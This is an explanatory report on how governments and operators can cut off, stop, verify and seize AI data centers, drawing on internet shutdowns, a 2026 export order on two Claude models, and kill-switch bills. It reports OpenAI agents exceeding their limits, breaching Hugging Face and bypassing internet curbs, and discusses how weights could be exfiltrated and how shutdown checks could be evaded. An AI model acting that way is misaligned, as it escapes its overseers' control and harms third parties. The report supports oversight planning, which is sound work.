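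A site may also have a satellite dish, a microwave link to a nearby tower or a mobile modem. These are slower than fiber, but any of them can carry typed commands or the text of a conversation with a model.

### Cables, carrier equipment and routes

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks. Each one controls blocks of numerical addresses and uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighboring networks which addresses they can reach through it. The neighbors pass these announcements on. When a network withdraws an announcement, routers elsewhere delete the route and can no longer direct data to those addresses, even though the cables and machines still work.

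Governments can also have carriers filter traffic, which means discarding some or all of the data passing through the carriers' network equipment. The table compares filtering with the other methods.

| Method | Who carries it out | What it can miss | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting or unplugging cables | People at the site or a nearby duct | Other cables, radio links | Minutes if unplugged; hours or days if cut |
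| Switching off equipment where carriers meet | Carrier or exchange staff, often remotely | Other carriers, private lines | Minutes |
| Withdrawing routes | The site's network staff or its carriers | Outgoing data, private lines | Minutes |
| Filtering traffic | Carriers with suitable equipment | Anything the filter lets through | Minutes, if the carriers remove every rule |

Unplugging network cables is usually better than cutting them, because a large cable contains hundreds of fibers that a repair crew would have to rejoin one by one, and some may serve other customers. Unplugged cables need a guard or a locked room, since anyone inside could plug them back in.

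Withdrawing routes is the weakest method against one building that belongs to a large company, because the company's other sites can announce the same addresses and carry the traffic to the building over private lines.

### Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021

Facebook's outage began with a mistake during maintenance. In a statement updated on October 5, Facebook (2021) blamed a faulty configuration change and ruled out malicious activity. A longer post by Facebook (2021) that day explained that an engineer's command to assess the capacity of the company's backbone had instead taken down every connection in it. The company had an audit tool to stop dangerous commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through.

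The backbone linked Facebook's data centers to each other and to the smaller facilities that connect with the rest of the internet. The smaller facilities also housed Facebook's domain name system (DNS) servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. The DNS servers automatically withdrew their BGP announcements if they couldn't reach the data centers, because that normally meant a fault at one location. This time every location lost its connection to the data centers at once, so all the DNS servers withdrew their announcements and became unreachable, even though they still worked.

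In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Martinho and Strickx describe the outage as seen from Cloudflare, outside Facebook's network. They saw a burst of routing changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC, and by about 15:50 the name facebook.com had stopped working. Some of Facebook's other addresses still had routes but were of little use without the names. The name worked again at about 21:20, after five and a half hours.

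The servers stayed on but had no requests to answer, and power use at individual data centers reportedly fell by tens of megawatts. Inspectors could use the same effect at an AI site. If the site mainly serves users, its power draw should fall soon after a network cut. If the draw stays high, the chips are probably still training a model or doing other work inside the site.

Facebook's staff could not connect remotely because both the normal connection and the separate emergency one had failed. Many of the internal tools they would have used to find the fault had also failed because they depended on DNS. The company sent engineers to the data centers, but strict security delayed their entry, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access.

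Once the backbone was up, Facebook restored its services gradually because a sudden jump in power use could have damaged electrical systems and a flood of requests could have crashed the software again. Apps and users kept retrying, and Cloudflare's DNS service was handling 30 times as many queries as usual. Facebook had practiced by taking whole regions offline, but never the entire backbone. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) puts the full outage at about six hours.

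One command had therefore disconnected data centers around the world, which no single government could have done by contacting carriers. A government could order the developer to use the same kind of control, if the developer cooperates. But officials who plan to cut the network first and then have the operator shut down the servers remotely risk the same lockout. They should get technicians into the building before the cut, or keep one slow management line open. A line limited to one megabit per second is enough for typed commands, but sending a terabyte of weights over it would take three months.

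### Egypt, January 2011

Egypt's government ordered carriers to cut connections on the night of January 27, 2011, during mass protests. CircleID's *Internet in Egypt offline* (2011) reported that Vodafone had confirmed the order covered services in parts of the country. According to Scientific American, five large providers shut down an average of about three minutes apart, which suggests that each may have received a phone call. James Cowie of the monitoring company Renesys described the same sequence in the Los Angeles Times' *Egyptian government shuts off nearly all Internet service* and said that no single switch had been flipped.

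The providers withdrew their BGP routes. Lantern, which develops tools for getting around censorship, cites measurements from *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (2011) showing that about 2,500 of the 2,928 Egyptian address blocks then visible disappeared within 20 minutes, starting at 22:12 GMT, and that only 176 were left by 23:30. Renesys counted about 3,500 withdrawn routes and initially called the withdrawal "virtually simultaneous", in a post quoted by LWN's *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011). The counts differ because monitors see different sets of routes, but the more detailed timings support Cowie's account that the routes were withdrawn in sequence.

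In Computerwoche's *How Egypt pulled its internet plug*, Rodney Joffe of the DNS company Neustar said that traffic stopped within seconds of each withdrawal, or "at most a couple of minutes". Most of the 20 minutes was presumably spent reaching the providers and waiting for their staff to act. *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January*, by RIPE NCC, the body that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, shows increased routing activity from 20:30, which may have been an earlier sign of the shutdown.

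Some connections stayed up, at least at first. Noor Data Network, which served the Egyptian stock exchange, was still online on the evening of January 28, according to CircleID. The government disconnected Egyptian customers, but the fiber routes between Europe and Asia that cross Egypt appeared unaffected, according to NForce's *Egypt leaves the internet (and returns)* (2011).

Data could still leave some of the disconnected networks. Lantern notes that computers infected with a worm kept sending traffic after their routes had disappeared, because nobody had filtered outgoing packets. Ordinary file transfers would have failed, since the sender needs confirmations from the receiver. But software written for the purpose could send a file one way, with enough redundant data for the receiver to fill any gaps. Withdrawing routes is therefore a poor way, on its own, to keep a model's weights inside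 a data center.

Restoring the routes was as quick as removing them. They began to return at 09:29 GMT on February 2, and more than 2,500 blocks were back 27 minutes later. Nobody had to repair anything, which is the main advantage of this method after a false alarm.

### Iran, January to May 2026

Iran's government shut down the internet twice in 2026 and mostly left the routes in place. The first shutdown began on January 8, during nationwide protests, and traffic recovered more fully from January 27 after two brief restorations. The second, much longer shutdown began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked the country. Cloudflare (2026) saw traffic start to drop sharply at about 10:30 a.m. local time that day, falling to well under 1 percent of its earlier level.

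Internet Society graphs show that in January, traffic took about 45 minutes to fall to almost nothing while BGP looked normal. Cloudflare found that Iran's announcements for IPv4, the older and more widely used type of internet address, stayed fairly stable through both shutdowns. Announcements for the newer type, IPv6, had nearly vanished several hours before the January cut. Cloudflare concludes that Iran probably filtered traffic or used a whitelist, which blocks all connections except approved ones. Anyone checking only the public routing tables would have thought most of Iran was still online. Inspectors would therefore have to measure a data center's traffic to confirm that it is isolated.

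Less is public about how the order reached carriers in Iran than in Egypt. In *Iran's internet slowly returns but remains heavily filtered*, Combs (2026) reports that in early February, while access was still restricted, the deputy communications minister said the restrictions were "beyond the control of the Ministry of Communications". Another part of the state had apparently imposed them. If carriers take orders from several authorities, a government also needs a clear rule about who can order connections restored.

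A whitelist lets some traffic through, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) reports that Iran reserved full access for elites. Some Iranians could also use the satellite service Starlink, but terminals were scarce. Combs quotes an analyst who describes jammers built for such satellites and door-to-door seizures of terminals. Tehran residents at times paid about $7.50 per gigabyte for data. At that price, a terabyte would have cost about $7,500, which would do little to deter someone determined to send out a valuable model.

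Service came back slowly. President Masoud Pezeshkian's government announced that full access would return within 24 hours, but an administrative court then suspended the underlying decision, according to Finance.ua's *В Иране возобновилась работа интернета после трех месяцев блокировки* (2026). Traffic still began rising on May 26, after 2,093 hours offline by the count of the monitoring group NetBlocks, according to Dovhaniuk's *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*.

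That day's peak was only 40 percent of the highest level Cloudflare had seen in 2026, and nearly 92 percent of web requests came from Tehran. NetBlocks put connectivity at about 86 percent of its earlier level. This figure is much higher because NetBlocks measures whether devices can connect, not how much data they transfer. On June 5, ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) still described connections as extremely slow, with many apps restricted. By September, international access had returned to its level before the latest restrictions, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*.

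Egypt restored most of its routes in under half an hour, so Iran's long recovery was probably due more to political disagreement and a choice to keep filtering than to any technical obstacle. Kazakhstan's government also chose when to end its five-day shutdown in 2022.

### Shutting down the whole internet, or isolating one site

If an AI system had already spread across many countries, a national shutdown would leave most of its copies connected. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of the US research organization RAND examines three ways the United States could try to shut down the internet worldwide in response, and finds serious problems with each.

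One option is to withdraw routes, as Egypt did, but through the Tier 1 providers, the large carriers that form the internet's backbone. If they all withdrew their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control nearly all of them at the same time, and many are foreign. Automatic systems might also reverse the changes, and a capable AI system might set up other routes through smaller networks.

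Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of DNS, the internet's naming system, which makes DNS look easier to attack. Nine are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all the root servers went down, other computers would have stored copies of the information, and Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. Facebook's outage shows how much people depend on names, but an AI system could use numerical addresses instead if it had them.

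Vermeer is most skeptical of disconnecting the hardware. There are more than 1,000 internet exchanges, where networks swap traffic, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. He thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. But private lines and satellites would remain, and he judges it impossible to complete a physical disconnection quickly enough to be useful.

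At best, any of these measures would contain the system, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI system that has spread worldwide. He also concludes that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing such a spread matters most. His case is strong for the scenario he chose, especially since a shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, payments and the response to the AI system.

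The same reasons do not apply to a single data center. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating particular networks or cutting power to data centers. The internet is hard to shut down because it has many alternative paths, but one building has a limited number of cables, most of which have billing records. The government doesn't need foreign carriers to agree, and the rest of the country stays online. If the site's network drawings are accurate, officials could isolate it as follows.

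1. They identify every carrier, private line and radio link from the drawings, carrier records and an inspection of the roof.
2. They place technicians in the rooms where cables enter, with someone who can recognize the tenant's connections in a shared building.
3. At an agreed minute, the carriers switch off their ports and the technicians unplug the cables, including the private ones.
4. They check that no traffic is passing and search for satellite terminals and mobile modems.

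Preparation might take days, while the third step could take seconds or minutes. Missing a line would be much more serious at a data center than in Egypt, where 6 percent of the address blocks stayed up with little effect on most of the public. A single working fiber can carry every file out of the building. The Brown University white paper raises the same concern about missed paths.

### What an isolated AI site can still do

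A training run that uses only the chips on site can continue if the site already has the training data, as Lablup's cluster did. The run can also keep saving checkpoints to local storage. Staff in the building can use any model whose weights are stored there, and a model that controls programs on the local machines can keep running them.

The site could also restart from its drives after a power cut, unless it depends on login systems, encryption keys or software downloads at another site. Facebook's recovery tools had a similar dependency, on a DNS service that the outage had made unreachable. With such a dependency, an isolated training run might continue only until its next hardware failure. Meta's Llama 3 run had an unexpected interruption about every three hours, so on a cluster of that size, an operator who had not prepared for isolation might lose the run the same day. An operator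 who had prepared could keep it going as long as power, cooling and spare parts lasted.

If the site gets the encryption keys for its drives from outside, officials could cut the network and then briefly cut all power, including the UPS. Only encrypted copies of the weights would then remain in the building. This would work only if nobody had stored the keys inside, so officials would have to find that out beforehand.

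Other work stops at once. Users can no longer reach the models on site, although the developer's routing software may send their requests to another data center. A model running on site can't send commands to outside computers, move money or use online accounts. But programs it has already started on outside machines can continue without it, and so can any copy of the model running elsewhere.

Cutting the link between sites would also halt any training run they share, even if both kept their power, because their chips need to exchange results. Meta's AI links and the network between Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites exist partly for such runs. Engineers could later reconfigure the run to use the chips at one site, provided that site had a complete checkpoint and enough memory, though it would run more slowly. The host government has no control over whether they do this at a site abroad.

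### How long it takes to copy the weights

A network cut is also the main way to stop someone from sending the weights to another site. One terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so copying it takes 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes, at 10 gigabits per second, and 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. The table adds slower and faster connections, and assumes that the sender can use the full connection without delays.

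| Connection speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes 20 seconds |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |
| 51.2 terabits per second (one Meta fiber pair) | 0.16 seconds |

Drive speed also limits how fast a server can send the weights. The four flash drives in the *Breaking the Ice* study could together read 25 gigabytes (200 gigabits) per second, so one server could fill a 100-gigabit line. Filling one of Meta's fiber pairs would take about 256 such servers, each sending a different part of the weights. Storing the weights in a more compact format could cut the transfer time by half or more, usually with some loss of quality.

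Officials who wait until they notice copying are therefore likely to act too late. At 10 gigabits per second, they would have less than 13 minutes to detect the transfer, decide what to do and reach every carrier. Egypt's main withdrawals took 20 minutes. In that time, someone at a site whose provider went down last could have sent a full copy at 10 gigabits per second, or 15 at 100 gigabits per second. To prevent this, officials would have to cut all the lines at once, before anyone at the site knows about the cut.

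Limiting the speed of outgoing connections in advance would give officials more time. Chatbot users receive mostly text, which needs very little capacity. At 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second and about four bytes per token, 10,000 simultaneous users would receive roughly 32 megabits per second, before network overhead. A site that served only text could probably manage with a far slower outgoing line than usual. At 100 megabits per second, copying a terabyte would take most of a day, and a long transfer at full speed would be easier to notice. Sites that produce video or share training with other sites need much faster lines, so the limit would be impractical for them.

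Someone could still carry the weights out on a portable drive after the network is cut or slowed, so guards would also have to search people leaving the building. Cutting the network can't contain the weights if the developer already keeps a copy at another site, as most developers do with a model in public use.

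## The 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: telling the operator to stop

A developer can simultaneously switch a model off at every site that runs it, including sites abroad, which no utility or telecom carrier can do. On June 12, 2026, the US government sent Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, a letter restricting who could use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That same day, Anthropic moved to switch both models off for every customer.

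### What the order demanded

The letter was an export-control directive. Export controls limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, which in US practice can include giving a foreigner access inside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government cited national security authorities and told the company to suspend all access to the two models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general public shutdown.

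Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying, probably because it could not tell its users' nationalities. An account usually comes with an email address, a payment card and an internet address, which suggest where someone is but not their nationality. Users who reach a model through a business customer's product are even harder to identify, because the business may send thousands of people's requests through one account. Anthropic described the order as recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and it could not have checked that many nationalities in an evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's summary, advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

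The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic's statement, dated the same day, describes the removal as under way, so the company acted within about six and a half hours, or nine and a half if it dates its posts by California time. The technical work probably took only a small part of that time, since Anthropic's lawyers also had to read the letter and its managers had to decide that a partial block would not be enough.

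Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the grounds for it. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. The company had reviewed a demonstration and said it exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in making the government's evidence look weak.

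Access returned after about 18 days. A large model reloads in minutes, so settling the dispute presumably took most of that time.

### What the order left running

The order did not halt any data center. Anthropic said its other models would stay available, so it could load them onto the chips that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been using. The order did not require Anthropic to turn off any servers, stop any training runs or delete any files.

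At least some internal use could continue too. The order barred foreign employees but not American ones, and an employer can check the nationality of its staff far more easily than that of its customers. Anthropic could therefore have let American staff keep using both models for research and programming. Its statement covers customers and foreign employees but doesn't say whether American staff kept access. A government worried about what outsiders might do with a model may not mind such use. But if the danger is the model itself, internal use matters more than public use, because staff may give the model access to the company's code and servers.

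The order worked everywhere because the government had authority over the developer. A country that hosted some of the servers but had no such authority could have stopped only those servers.

### What an operator can turn off

Switching off public access is the mildest of several steps an operator can take. The times below are estimates for a well-run site whose staff are ready to act, based on common software settings and the 100-megawatt example site with 6,900 eight-chip servers.

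| Step | Time | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests | Seconds to minutes | Model loaded; internal use and training continue |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds to about an hour | Any work that doesn't need those credentials |
| Cancel jobs | About 30 seconds, or minutes with a final checkpoint | Servers on, files intact |
| Unload weights | Seconds to minutes | Copies on drives, ready to reload in minutes |
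| Switch servers off remotely | About 5 to 15 minutes | Files intact; staff can restart from a desk |
| Power down the hall | Half an hour or more by hand | Files intact; restart takes hours or days |

Staff refuse requests by changing a setting on the servers that receive them. New requests then fail, but answers already in progress finish unless staff cut them off too. This was enough to comply with the June order. Refusing requests does little to stop AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out long tasks, because an agent may work for hours after a single request.

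Revoking an agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses) stops it from logging in to other systems. But many systems issue temporary passes that work until they expire, which can take an hour. The agent can also keep working on anything that needs no login, and staff may not have a complete list of its credentials.

Canceling a job ends the program itself. By default, Kubernetes, the server management software that OpenAI uses, gives a program 30 seconds to close before killing it. But Kubernetes replaces programs that stop unexpectedly, and many training clusters restart failed runs automatically. Staff have to turn off these restart rules first, or the job will start again.

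When a serving program ends, it frees the chips' memory, but the weights remain on the drives. The server's ordinary memory often also keeps a temporary copy of recently read files, which makes reloading faster. An operator who unloads the weights without deleting them has therefore stopped the model only until someone restarts it.

The small management computer in each server can cut power to the main processors. If a control program sends this command to 100 servers at a time and each group takes five seconds, the site's 69 groups will be off in just under six minutes. An orderly shutdown adds a few minutes for programs to close. Anyone with the right password can restore power just as quickly.

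To prevent a remote restart, someone also has to cut power to the management computers by opening breakers or pressing an emergency power-off button, if there is one. Staff should first copy the job records to a safe place, since inspectors will want them later.

An order to "stop the model" could mean many things, and an operator who dislikes it will choose the mildest step that fits the wording. A useful order would therefore name the model, specify which of public service, internal use and training must stop, and state who may approve a restart.

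### OpenAI's pauses, July to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing exceeded their limits and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI told the public on July 21.

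Nine days had passed since the intrusion began. OpenAI could have ended the agents' jobs in under a minute at any point, but this ability was of little use for most of that time because OpenAI did not know that the agents were the cause.

OpenAI then paused parts of its own work. On August 7, it paused any internal work on its unreleased Astra model that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On August 18, it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers.

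A second pause in September was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run exceeded its limits, and OpenAI stopped that run. The company then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a finished model. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer. OpenAI's wording does not cover less capable models, and it is unclear whether "with tool-use" limits all three activities or only inference, which anyone checking compliance would need to know.

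In its August pauses, OpenAI held back training and kept its public service running, whereas Anthropic, under the June order, ended public use of two models and could continue training others. OpenAI also chose the scope of its pauses and could decide when to end them.

OpenAI says it is building an automated shutdown. That could save the time spent waking staff and getting them to agree, but something still has to recognize the problem and trigger the shutdown. OpenAI didn't recognize that its own agents had taken part in the July intrusion until a week after it ended.

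### Checking that the work has stopped

A company that reports it has stopped may be mistaken or lying, so a government needs its own evidence. For the June order, the simplest check was for anyone with an account to send the models a request and see whether it failed. A failed request would show that the public service was closed, but not whether staff or a few favored customers still had access.

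Electricity use is harder for an operator to falsify, because the utility owns the main meter. Suppose each of the example site's 6,900 servers draws 14.5 kilowatts when busy and 3 kilowatts when idle. Leaving cooling aside, the site would draw 100 megawatts when busy and about 20.7 when idle. If the operator reports that all work has stopped but the meter shows 26.5 megawatts, about 500 servers are probably still working (5,800 extra kilowatts ÷ 11.5 extra kilowatts per busy server ≈ 500).

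The main meter would not reveal a much smaller operation. Two busy servers, enough to run a trillion-parameter model, would add 23 kilowatts to the idle load. That is about 0.1 percent, which is less than the error of many utility meters. Meters closer to the servers would work better. The 14 or so servers behind one power distribution unit would draw 42 kilowatts when idle and 65 with two busy, which is easy to spot. Officials would also need meters on any generators and on-site power plant, since the utility's meter doesn't record the electricity they produce.

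Electricity use does not show which AI model a data center is running. After the June order, Anthropic's sites could have complied fully while drawing as much power as before, because their chips could run the company's other models.

Monitoring network traffic leaves different gaps. A carrier can spot a long transfer that might be someone copying weights, but encryption usually hides the contents. One person reading a model's answers needs only about 3 kilobits per second, too little to notice among a data center's other traffic. A training run might send nothing out.

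A scheduler's log can show what the chips were doing, because it records each job, the servers it used, when it ran and who started it. But the operator controls the log, and staff can run programs outside the scheduler or label a forbidden job as a permitted one. If the site continuously sent copies of its log to a government-controlled computer, staff could not edit old entries, though they could still enter false ones. Inspectors could also calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code based on a file's contents, for each model file and compare it with the banned model's. A tiny change to the weights would produce a new fingerprint, so this method would catch careless violations more reliably than deliberate evasion.

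Inspectors on site can read local meters, talk to staff and, with administrator access, list the programs running on a server. They cannot tell from the hardware which model is loaded. Checking all 6,900 servers at one minute each would take one person 115 hours, so they would probably check a random sample. If 69 servers (1 percent) were secretly running, checking 300 would find at least one about 95 percent of the time. If only two were running, the chance would be less than 9 percent. Inspectors also see only one building, and the developer may be running the same model in another country.

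The methods work best together. An operator who falsifies the job records still has to explain the electricity use, and one who shifts the work to a small generator has to hide the generator from inspectors. Even so, officials can be far more confident that a large training run has stopped than that nobody is using the model.

### The American and British shutdown proposals

Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed making companies prepare for such orders. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the US bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, worked with him on it, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

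The table draws on the U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

| | US bill | UK amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Companies that offer a model to others | Data center operators |
| Must have ready | Ways to stop the model running, end or suspend access, and shut it down | Equipment for a shutdown, a secure channel to the government, regular drills |
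| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | Reasonable grounds to believe AI has contributed to a compromise that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Enforcement | Government audit; fines of up to $20 million a day | A criminal offense; officials could close premises and turn systems off |
| Restart | No set conditions | Incident report and preventive measures first |

The US bill covers models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at cloud prices, and earned their company at least $500 million in the previous year. At $3 per chip-hour, $100 million would rent all 55,000 chips at the example site for about 25 days. The Homeland Security secretary would have to consider requiring graduated responses, such as slowing the model down, disabling a capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

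After an emergency order, the company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and operating data, notify users and confirm its compliance. The department would then have to verify that compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The bill sets no deadline in hours. It also doesn't list stopping a training run among the required capabilities, although a broad reading of "shut down" might include it.

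The fines would matter much more to smaller companies. Twenty million dollars is about 15 days' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but three and a half hours' for one that earns $50 billion.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The testing exclusion may be the smaller obstacle, because the bill defines red-teaming, a type of adversarial testing, as happening in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's systems were outside any such environment. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the bill would not cover the model because it was unreleased.

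The British amendment has a similar gap. It covers AI systems made available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services, which seems to leave out a model that only its developer uses. In other respects it is closer to what a shutdown requires. A secure channel would prevent doubts like those in Sichuan in 2021 about whether an order is genuine. Drills would reveal a missing password or a breaker that doesn't open. The site would also need to complete a review before resuming, so the operator could not switch everything back on that evening.

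Neither proposal is law. On November 26, 2026, the US bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to chair their caucus, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends.

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that Britain's House of Commons had not considered NC12 by June 3 and debated new clauses to the wider bill on June 16. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed his own version. The government resisted it, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

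On October 19, the government instead tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, with sanctions for refusal. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as proposed legislation. Jack Miller, in *Cyber security*, objects that the AI clause depends on a company having lost oversight of an agent, when many companies never had it. Inspection powers could still help with a later shutdown, because officials would know more about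 the systems they wanted to stop.

### Objections to a legal off switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the US government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. Anthropic acted on the June order the same day, which suggests that an order can work quickly when the developer controls the model and knows what to turn off. The July intrusion supports Thierer's view, because OpenAI did not identify its agents for over a week. The bill also gives companies up to 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it, which is too long to help in a fast attack.

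DW reports concerns that future models might learn to bypass a kill switch, and notes that the US bill would still rely on private companies to cooperate. Both problems are worse if the switch is only software that the model or its developer can change. A breaker that an engineer opens by hand is much harder for a model to interfere with, and the British amendment would let officials enter a site and turn systems off themselves. The US bill relies more on fines and court action, so it would be less effective against a company that is willing to pay or unable to act.

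TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown would also disrupt businesses that use the model. Hospitals or utilities might depend on it by then. The US bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving work to a backup system. In June, Anthropic's customers lost two models but could switch to its others, although a company that had built its product around one model would still have faced disruption. An order covering all of a developer's models would remove that option.

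Thierer thinks the power is more likely to be misused than to stop a disaster. He also fears that companies would only meet the government's minimum standard, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. The first worry is reasonable, but the government disabled two models in June without this bill. Anthropic, which received the June order, wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Under the bill, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, the government would have to answer within five days of that request, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The order would stay in force throughout. That is more process than Anthropic described in June. Companies can exceed a minimum standard, and regulators can test shutdown procedures with drills, though only the British proposal requires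 drills.

ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes Lord Clement-Jones calling his proposed powers a "vital safety net" and reports the view that Britain needs to rely less on foreign technology. Smith also describes the country as dependent on American and Chinese models. If a developer serves British users from Virginia, shutting down every data center in Britain would not stop the model. A minister in London would have to ask the developer to block British users, have carriers filter the traffic or persuade Washington to send another letter.

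## Megaupload and CyberBunker: seizing servers

If a developer ignores an order to stop, the government can seize the machines. It can remove them from the building or take legal and physical control of them where they stand, which is called seizing in place. US authorities mostly seized servers in place when they shut down Megaupload, a file-storage service, in January 2012. German police faced a harder target in September 2019, when they raided CyberBunker, a data center for criminals inside a former NATO bunker.

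### Megaupload, January 2012

Megaupload let people store and share large files online. US prosecutors charged it with copyright infringement, money laundering and racketeering. In a court filing, the United States (2012) said that on January 19, 2012, investigators carried out search warrants around the world and police arrested four defendants in New Zealand, followed shortly by a fifth in the Netherlands. Users lost access to their files on January 19.

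Megaupload rented most of its servers, including 1,103 in the United States and Canada from the hosting company Carpathia. Those 1,103 servers held about 25 million gigabytes of data. Carpathia Hosting's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) says that nearly 570 of them were in a data center in Ashburn, Virginia. US agents seized those but left them in the building, copying some completely and taking selected data from others. Copying all 25 million gigabytes over a single 10-gigabit-per-second connection would have taken about 230 days.

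Canadian police took away Megaupload servers in Toronto. According to Leaseweb's *Statement on former client MegaUpload* (2013), Dutch investigators confiscated 60 servers that Megaupload owned and sent them to the United States, but left 630 that it rented from Leaseweb.

| Servers | What the authorities did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 570 at Carpathia's site in Ashburn | Copied selected data, left the machines | Carpathia moved them to storage |
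| Some servers in Toronto | Removed them | Police still had them two months later |
| 60 owned by Megaupload in the Netherlands | Removed them | Shipped to the United States |
| 630 rented from Leaseweb | Left them | Leaseweb began wiping them after a year |
| Machines at Cogent, another US host | Copied selected data | Cogent kept a backup on 16 drives |

Seizing the servers in place was the quickest method for the US agents. On January 27, eight days after the raid, prosecutors wrote that they had finished their search and no longer controlled the servers. They added that the hosting companies might start deleting data as early as February 2.

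### The cost of keeping the servers

Carpathia would normally have wiped the servers and rented them to someone else, but it kept the data because several parties had an interest in it. Megaupload wanted it for its defense, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted innocent users to get their files back. The film studios wanted the data preserved for possible lawsuits but objected to anyone else receiving it.

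Keeping the servers powered and connected in rented space cost Carpathia about $9,000 a day. By late March it had spent more than $500,000 (Perry 2012, *Company*). At that rate, storage costs would have reached the hardware's book value of $1.25 million in less than five months. Carpathia therefore began moving the servers to its own building, at a cost of $65,000 for transport and an estimated $37,000 a month for space.

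Carpathia asked the court to make someone else pay for keeping the servers, make someone else take them, or let it delete the data. The United States refused to pay or to take the servers. It argued that the $37,000 was probably a bookkeeping entry for space that would otherwise be empty, and that the matter was a private dispute between Carpathia and its former customer. But it also objected to Megaupload getting the servers back, because Megaupload might move them abroad or use them to restart the business.

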